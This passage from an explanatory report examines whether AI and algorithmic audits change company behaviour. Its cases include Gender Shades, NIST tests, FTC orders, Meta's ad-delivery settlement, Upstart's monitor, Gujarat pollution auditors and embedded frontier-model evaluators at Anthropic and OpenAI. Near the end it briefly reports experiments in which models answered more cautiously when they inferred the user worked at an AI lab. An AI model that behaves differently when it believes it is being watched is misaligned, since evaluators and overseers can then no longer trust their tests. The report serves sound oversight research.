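| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

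The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had run this test on them in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women, later measured at 31%, might have been 50% in 2017 or might have been the same. Kairos had also responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the audit may have influenced Kairos too. Five companies, none of them chosen at random, are also too few to rule out other differences between them.

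The named companies might have improved anyway, since face-analysis software was getting better quickly. Their software's errors fell most for darker-skinned women and hardly at all for lighter-skinned men. This is consistent with a response to the audit, but general improvement would also have shown up mainly in the other groups, because the software already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

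The companies' own announcements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions, and IBM released its version the day before Buolamwini presented the study at a conference. A company may credit an audit for an upgrade it had already planned, but the timing suggests that the audit at least led IBM to release its upgrade sooner.

Both rounds also used the same photographs, so the companies may have improved more on those faces than on faces in general. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper gave enough detail for others to build a similar collection. IBM tested its software on its own replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers with a confidence score above 99%. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 16.97% for the same group.

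The audit probably sped up the repairs, but nobody can say by how much. The repairs also had a downside for Flickr users. To make its training data more diverse, IBM built a collection of faces from their photographs without their agreement.

In June 2020, after protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the facial-recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades in calls for such limits, but the protests are a more obvious cause of these decisions than the error rates it reported.

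### Repeated public tests of face recognition

Gender Shades had one follow-up, whereas the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face-recognition software continually. Developers submit their algorithms, with no closing date, and NIST publishes the results under the developers' names. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) was the sixteenth edition in about two years.

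NIST (2017) was already reporting how errors varied with age and country of birth six months before Gender Shades came out. Large gaps remained in 2019, when NIST examined 189 algorithms by sex, age, and race or country of birth. When algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, as a passport gate does, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. This task differs from guessing a person's sex, so the repairs after Gender Shades would not necessarily have helped with it.

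Some developers did much better than others. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches when searching for one face among many. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*, an industry association complained that the media paid too much attention to the poor performers. Both have a point, because the good results show that large gaps were technically avoidable. However, if the most accurate algorithms also tend to have the smallest gaps, general improvements in accuracy could shrink the gaps without any developer reacting to NIST's figures.

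One way to separate general progress from work on a disparity is to track the ratio of error rates between groups over time. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 10 in 100,000 pairs of white faces and 100 in 100,000 pairs of Black faces. If general progress halves both rates, the ratio is still ten to one. If the developer also works on the disparity, the rates might fall to 5 and 10, a ratio of two to one. NIST publishes error rates by sex and region of birth for each developer, so outsiders can do this calculation.

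Even a fall in the ratio would not prove that public testing caused it, because press coverage and campaigns also put pressure on the whole industry. A fairer test would compare developers that NIST had tested for years with developers submitting for the first time. Both groups would have access to the same technology, but NIST would have published earlier gaps only for the first. Developers also choose what to submit, and ITIF notes that some of the algorithms are never used outside the laboratory, so an improvement in NIST's results may not reach the product that a police force buys.

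### Orders against false claims

NIST's results can also expose false claims. IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as unbiased and one of the most accurate on the market. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST's tests undermined these claims. The training images showed only about 100,000 people, not the millions the company had claimed. The FTC also said that IntelliVision lacked adequate support for its claim that nobody could fool the software with a photograph or video.

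The FTC's order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Each violation can cost the company up to $51,744, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision*.

The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. The order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence.

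Neither company has to improve its software. IntelliVision can comply with its order by deleting a sentence from its website and selling the same product. The deterrence model predicts this response when a repair costs more than the claim is worth. Buyers get a more honest description, but people the software misidentifies benefit only if buyers then choose something better.

### Meta's housing advertisements

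The US government went further with Meta by requiring it to change the system itself. Facebook had faced complaints about discriminatory advertising since 2016. It agreed to reforms in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but a later outside audit found that one of its tools for choosing an audience was still biased.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the case. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. That sum is trivial for Meta, but the settlement also required it to build a new ad delivery system and submit to court oversight until 27 June 2026.

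The settlement measures what it calls "variance", the difference between the people who could have seen an advertisement and those to whom Meta showed it:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

The eligible share is a group's share of all the advertisements that users in the target audience received over the previous 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. For example:

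| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivered share | 10% | 16% | 66% | 8% |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 11 | 2 |

The differences add up to 22 points, and the variance is half of that, 11%. Meta would have to move 11% of the showings between groups to match the eligible audience. Its new system tries to do this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide which advertisement each user sees.

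Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the share of housing advertisements that must have a variance of no more than 10%, and the share that must have no more than 5%. The targets rose in stages. These are the first and final targets for advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, with the results that Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed:

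| | First target | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement and got exactly the same percentages. This rules out errors in the final arithmetic but not in the totals. Guidehouse did not have the underlying records, so it invented a data set to test how Meta processes them. In that test, the random noise Meta adds to protect users' privacy made the results look worse, lowering the share of advertisements with a variance of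 up to 5% from 54.2% to 32.9%. Meta also has to estimate users' race from their surnames and postcodes, and Guidehouse found that the results depend on how certain an estimate must be before Meta counts it.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, checked the system without relying on Meta's figures. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for things such as hair products, golf and university courses. In each pair they labelled one advertisement as housing, which switches the new system on, and left the other unlabelled. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it was below 5% with the system.

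The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system switched on. The test therefore shows that the system delivers different advertisements to a similar mix of people, but it could not detect whether the system was steering every advertisement towards the same wrong mix.

They also found side effects that Meta's targets do not measure. With the system on, an advertisement reached on average 9.82% fewer people for the same budget, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, the variance would be zero even if Meta showed an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman.

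The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all showings. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out most of what users see. Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer check for this, though they do not claim that Meta did it.

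Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where it has no agreed targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under each label to three audiences:

| Label on the advertisement | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43% to 44% |
| Jobs or credit | 55% to 60% |
| None | 60% to 65% |

The estimated eligible share was 42%, so the system met the 10% limit only under the housing label. This comparison is more informative than most because the company, technology and advertisement were the same while the legal obligation differed. But it covers only one advertisement, and Meta may have had other reasons to treat the categories differently.

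### Upstart's lending model

Upstart agreed to outside monitoring without a court order. Its lending platform uses an AI model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, based partly on their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart charged more to people who had attended colleges with many Black or Hispanic students than to similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company.

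That December, Upstart signed an agreement with the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Under the agreement, the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model for adverse effects on protected groups and, if it found any, look for a less discriminatory model that predicted repayment just as well.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports no strong evidence that any single input worked as a stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, but it does report that the model approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate. The monitor, Relman Colfax, had explained in an earlier report that it measured this gap without adjusting for creditworthiness and that the gap alone did not prove a violation. It also identified an alternative model that would probably have been workable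 and would have narrowed the gap. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended a method for choosing future models instead of a particular replacement.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations. It improved the tests for unequal effects that it runs before each update, and it now looks for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio is below 0.90, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. It also limited some inputs that could reveal an applicant's age. Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores before the testing began.

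The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should give up for a fairer model. In a made-up example, the current model scores 80.0 for accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.5 either way, and a fairer model scores 79.8. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score is within the current model's margin. Upstart would look at the difference between the two scores. Because both models make predictions about the same borrowers, much of the random error cancels out, and the difference of 0.2 might have a margin of only 0.1 either way. Upstart would then conclude that the fairer model is less accurate and reject it.

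Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference exists, but it does not show whether the difference matters to the business. Neither does the monitor's method, since the margin of error depends partly on how much data the company has. But developers tune the current model to score as well as possible, so nearly every alternative will score slightly lower. Relman Colfax warned that demanding equal accuracy could "largely favor process over substantive change". Upstart adopted the procedure for finding fairer models but rejected the rule that would most often have required it to use one.

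Upstart offered another technique for reducing disparities, but the monitor did not validate it. The company planned to use the technique for this purpose only when an impact ratio fell below 0.80.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to the monitor, because the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, separately required Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and to research less discriminatory alternatives.

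Upstart still got some favourable publicity from the process. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive welcomed the monitor's confirmation that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". The monitor had found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but considered them too small to investigate further. The executive did not mention the gap in approvals.

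### Which features go with change?

Birhane and colleagues looked more widely at what happens after audits and found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear. Only 14% of academic product audits mentioned accountability in their abstracts. Journalists' audits had the clearest effects, including the end of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. There was little public evidence that audits by consultancies had any effect. HireVue, for example, announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces only after a campaign group complained to the FTC.

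The review attributes these differences partly to how specific an audit is. Companies are more likely to respond when an audit names them and makes a precise demand, while the type of auditor and the timing matter less. However, the review compared hundreds of academic papers with the work of two prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, so it would probably have found journalists more effective in any case. Raji worked on both the review and the Gender Shades follow-up.

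Some evidence suggests that naming firms leads them to improve their systems. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii all improved theirs after Gender Shades named them, but IntelliVision kept advertising its software as free of bias after NIST published results under the company's name. New York employers must also publish audits under their own names, and most have published nothing. Naming a company seems to work best when the company cannot avoid the test and the press reports its result alongside its rivals' results.

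Repeat tests show whether a company has kept its promises. Without the second round of Gender Shades, the public would have had only IBM's figure of 3.46%. There is no such check on Upstart's new procedures now that the monitor has left. But a repeat test can't establish the cause of a change. Epic says it had started to redesign its sepsis model before outsiders published their criticism. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring of AI systems in 2026, around the time of an outside review, but the timing alone doesn't show that the review was the cause.

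An agreed metric makes it harder for a company to argue that it has already done enough. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the formula and targets before the first review, and Meta then met them. Upstart and its monitor had not agreed on how much accuracy could be lost, and their cooperation failed over that question. But a company may improve only what the metric covers, as Meta did when it balanced its audiences by reaching fewer people.

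Sanctions matter most when fixing a fault would hurt the firm commercially. Gender Shades had no legal force, but fixing the errors on darker-skinned women also made the software more accurate overall, so the companies had a commercial reason to do it. Fairer delivery made Meta's advertisements more expensive, and in the one available test Meta achieved it only where a court could enforce the targets. Upstart believed that a fairer model would be less accurate, and neither the monitor nor the campaign groups made it switch.

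## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Most AI auditors depend on the company they examine for this year's fee and next year's contract. An auditor who cares only about money gains by hiding a client's fault if:

chance of losing the client × value of its future business > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

As a made-up example, suppose an auditor who honestly reports bad results has a 50% chance of losing a client whose future business is worth $400,000. Honesty then costs the auditor $200,000 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $2 million, lying costs only $100,000 on average. A regulator can make honesty more profitable by taking away the client's power to dismiss the auditor, or by checking the auditor's work. Researchers tried both at once with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

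### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution board. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The rules were strict on paper. The board re-certified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

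Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

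The researchers and the board then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
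- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

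Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks found it. The new system cut that excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

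Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. In back-checks at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, one measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would cut that by about 43 milligrams per litre, a real improvement that would still leave the average plant far above the limit.

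The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's habit of saving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Those penalties included disconnecting a plant's utilities, which the board had done to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment.

### Which change made auditors more honest?

The experiment cannot answer this question because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would still attract customers, and back-checks would do little to stop that. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to cover the measurements, and a plant could cancel out the effect of higher pay with a bribe.

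Paying auditors for accuracy may have had its own effect. Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed at the same time.

The payment scheme also avoids a weakness of paying auditors for each fault they catch. In the inspection game, an auditor paid that way has little reason to look hard when most firms are honest. A Gujarat auditor could earn the top fee by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

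The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a government copied only part of the package, for example by making AI vendors pay into a central fund but still letting them choose their own auditors.

### What carries over to AI?

Pollution is easier to audit than most properties of an AI system. In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker measured the same outlet with the same technology and compared the result with a legal limit. The nearest AI equivalent is an impact ratio, since a second auditor with the same applicant records and pass mark should get the same number. Back-checks could therefore work well for New York's bias audits. The State Comptroller's staff have done something similar by reviewing published audits a second time, though no auditor's fee depended on the result.

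They would work less well for a question such as whether a developer's safeguards are "appropriate", because two careful assessors could honestly disagree. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to write what the other was likely to write. A second team could still check facts, such as whether the first auditor ran the tests it described.

The number of firms also matters. If 20% of audits are back-checked, an auditor with ten clients has an 89% chance of having at least one audit repeated, while an auditor with a single client has a 20% chance. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the study's plants in Gujarat. Hiring software has enough vendors for a similar scheme, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and few outsiders can assess them.

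Finally, honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the board could act on them. New York's audit law sets no pass mark, so adopting Gujarat's reforms might make the city's audits more accurate without making hiring fairer.

### HireVue and audit-washing

HireVue's audit shows how a client can shape the public presentation of an audit even if the auditor reports honestly. In January 2021 the company announced the results in a press release, quoting the finding by its auditor, the consultancy ORCAA, that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. ORCAA had examined only the documentation of one assessment, for early-career candidates.

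Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, read the audit and objected in *Fast Company* magazine that it did not support such a broad claim. The audit had not covered the facial analysis for which critics had attacked HireVue. HireVue could reply that no law had required it to let an outsider in. The company also announced that it had dropped facial analysis, saying its own research had found that video added little to what applicants' words predicted.

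HireVue's press release covered more than the audit did, and people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could compare the two. This is audit-washing, even though ORCAA may have been right about the assessment it examined and HireVue may have hired ORCAA in good faith. To detect audit-washing, a reader needs to compare the firm's claim with a description of what the auditor examined.

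Even if auditors were assigned at random, a company could still claim that an honest, narrow audit covered more than it did. Requiring companies to include the auditor's description of the scope wherever they advertise the result would address this problem more directly.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's case shows the opposite problem, a broad conclusion based on limited checking. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC, which concluded that from February 2015 to February 2017 the company's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

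During that period, in December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A personality-quiz app had collected it from people who took the quiz and their friends. Facebook demanded that the consultancy delete the data but did not warn the users. The affair became a scandal only in March 2018, when a former employee of the consultancy spoke to the press. Facebook later estimated that it could have affected up to 87 million people.

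In Facebook's defence, the app had collected most of the data before the assessment period began, and Facebook had since limited what apps could learn about a user's friends. PwC was assessing controls, and a reasonable control can still fail to stop one dishonest developer. But Facebook knew about the failure for more than a year of the period that PwC assessed, and PwC still gave a favourable opinion. A regulator who relied on that opinion would have had no reason to look further.

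This was less clearly audit-washing because, unlike HireVue, Facebook did not use its assessment in advertising. The assessment's main reader was the FTC, and it addressed whether Facebook was obeying the settlement.

The FTC changed the assessor's terms in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. Facebook still pays for the assessments, but the FTC can now approve or remove the assessor, who has to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers assert.

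### Registers and standards for auditors

US states are starting to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations. Virginia has been more cautious, and its HB 797 orders a study of licensing such organisations.

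New York keeps no list of bias auditors, so a register would at least show who does this work and could let buyers look up an unfamiliar auditor. But Gujarat's board certified its auditors, limited how long they could serve one plant and could remove them from its list, and they still filed false reports. California's standards will probably have little effect on a dishonest auditor unless somebody repeats a sample of the audits.

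Lawmakers drafting laws of this kind must also decide whether an audit should protect a firm in court. An early draft of SB 813 would have let a developer use its certification as a defence against claims for injury or damage. Such protection gives firms a strong reason to volunteer for an audit, and it might have helped in New York, where an employer could fear that publishing a bad ratio would invite lawsuits. But it also gives firms more reason to look for a lenient auditor, because a pass that could save a developer $10 million in damages would be worth far more than one that only impressed customers. People harmed by a certified system could then lose their legal remedy because of an audit they had no part in choosing.

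### The White House accord

At federal level, AI companies have promised outside assessment without a law. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

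1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

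Having a board committee hire the auditor could give the auditor some protection from managers who want to launch a product on time. Since 2002, US law has similarly required a committee of independent directors to appoint a listed company's financial auditor and set the fee. But directors still work for the company's shareholders, who may also want a quick launch.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that dismissed a critical auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to be audited every year.

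Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and qualification rules would give established firms like it an advantage over newcomers. But the gap in the accord is real, and the disclosure requirement would apply to Schellman as well as its competitors.

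### Assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by letting outsiders work inside the company. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

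| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR has | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

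In each arrangement the developer chose the assessor. A request for delay can also have much the same effect as a veto, because a warning published six weeks after a model goes on sale is too late to affect the launch.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal the redacted information. This makes a dishonest redaction riskier for Anthropic, since METR can tell readers that something important is missing.

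The first results show that this right is useful but limited. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

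That is a legitimate worry, and withholding information may even serve safety if rivals would otherwise race harder. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Later reports will show whether the narrower terms let METR publish more.

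METR has also publicly disagreed with a company it was assessing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left this out. But the disagreement was fairly mild, and it does not show what would happen if METR concluded that a release was dangerous.

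### Who pays the embedded assessors?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose no fee, but it would lose access that an organisation evaluating frontier models needs.

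Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. It also says that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what information evaluators should see. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better.

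Accenture has a financial interest beyond the fee. It helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to large companies. Because Accenture helps to sell Claude, a damaging report on the model could hurt Accenture's own sales, and its evaluations do not clearly qualify as third-party audits, however careful they are.

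Social ties can compromise even an assessor who takes no money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic published METR's terms a month after SE Gyges wrote, but they do not resolve the objection about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners represent a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove them.

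Working in the auditee's office may create more such ties. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend staff at work drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating the auditors could limit the friendships, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

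An employee's account may also produce different test results. Krywko describes experiments by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in which models gave more cautious answers when they inferred that the user worked at an AI laboratory, though the differences were small on average. Assessors can reduce this risk by running some tests from ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer which ones.

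### The case for letting firms choose

A company that picks its own assessor can pick one that understands its systems. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and few organisations can supply such a team. A regulator that assigned auditors at random might send a firm that is good at checking hiring tools to test a frontier model for biological risks. Such mismatches would be rarer if the regulator chose at random only among assessors it had approved for that kind of work, but some kinds of work may have only one or two approved assessors.

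Companies can also act faster than governments. An AI developer can bring in an assessor weeks before a launch, whereas New York's enforcement department lacked expertise in AI. A public body could approve a panel of assessors in advance and assign one on the day a developer asks. The developer would lose little time and could no longer pick an assessor who seemed likely to give a favourable opinion.

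Supporters of firm-paid audits also argue that auditors have reputations to protect. An auditor with many clients should not risk losing them all to please one, and auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act have often given negative opinions on clients who paid them. This argument works when the people who rely on audits decide which auditors get business. In Gujarat the factories made that decision, and Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor there gained business by building a reputation for leniency.

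Large, well-known auditors can give in to the same pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely companies are to repay their debts. The study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more of the company's business at stake.

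Letting a firm pay its auditor is less dangerous if someone else can choose and dismiss the auditor. National banks in the United States largely fund their federal regulator through compulsory fees, but they cannot pick their examiners or withhold the fee after a bad report. AI developers could fund their auditors in the same way, through a levy based on revenue, with a public body appointing the auditors. The main obstacle is that the public body would need enough expertise to tell good auditors from bad ones and enough independence from the industry to appoint the good ones.

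## Do audits and seals raise trust, and in the right systems?

An honest audit helps buyers only if they respond to the result. Researchers have measured that response in three ways. Most ask people how much they trust a system (stated trust). Some record behaviour, such as whether people buy the system or follow its advice. A few test whether people trust better systems more than worse ones (calibrated trust).

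Suppose buyers rate their trust in two hiring tools from 0 to 100. One tool is good and the other is bad, but buyers can't tell which. In this made-up example, seals could have these effects:

| | Trust in good tool | Trust in bad tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool has a seal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both tools have a seal | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the good tool has a seal | 65 | 35 | 50 |

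Giving a seal to both a good AI tool and a bad one would raise average trust in a survey and might raise sales of both, but buyers would still be unable to tell them apart. Sales alone can therefore be as misleading as trust surveys. The information asymmetry shrinks only when buyers start to prefer the good tool. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, point out that researchers often judge calibration from general trust ratings, without objective evidence of how well the system performs.

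### Labels and stated trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census on age and sex. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in both systems, learned about a certification label, and then rated their trust again as if the systems had earned the label. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones, which are small to medium effects. Some of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find, because no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label.

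The survey used a real label from a Swiss foundation, whose auditors check 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label. Only two said its "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the before-and-after problem by showing a label to only some participants. Its three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, used fictional systems such as one that screens job applications. In all three, the label raised trust and the stated intention to use the system. In the largest experiment, trust rose by roughly 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The second experiment found increases of up to 2.6 points, but it recruited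 people through social media and direct messages, so the largest probably gives the better estimate. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust by about half a point more than a plain one, even though the list contained no test results.

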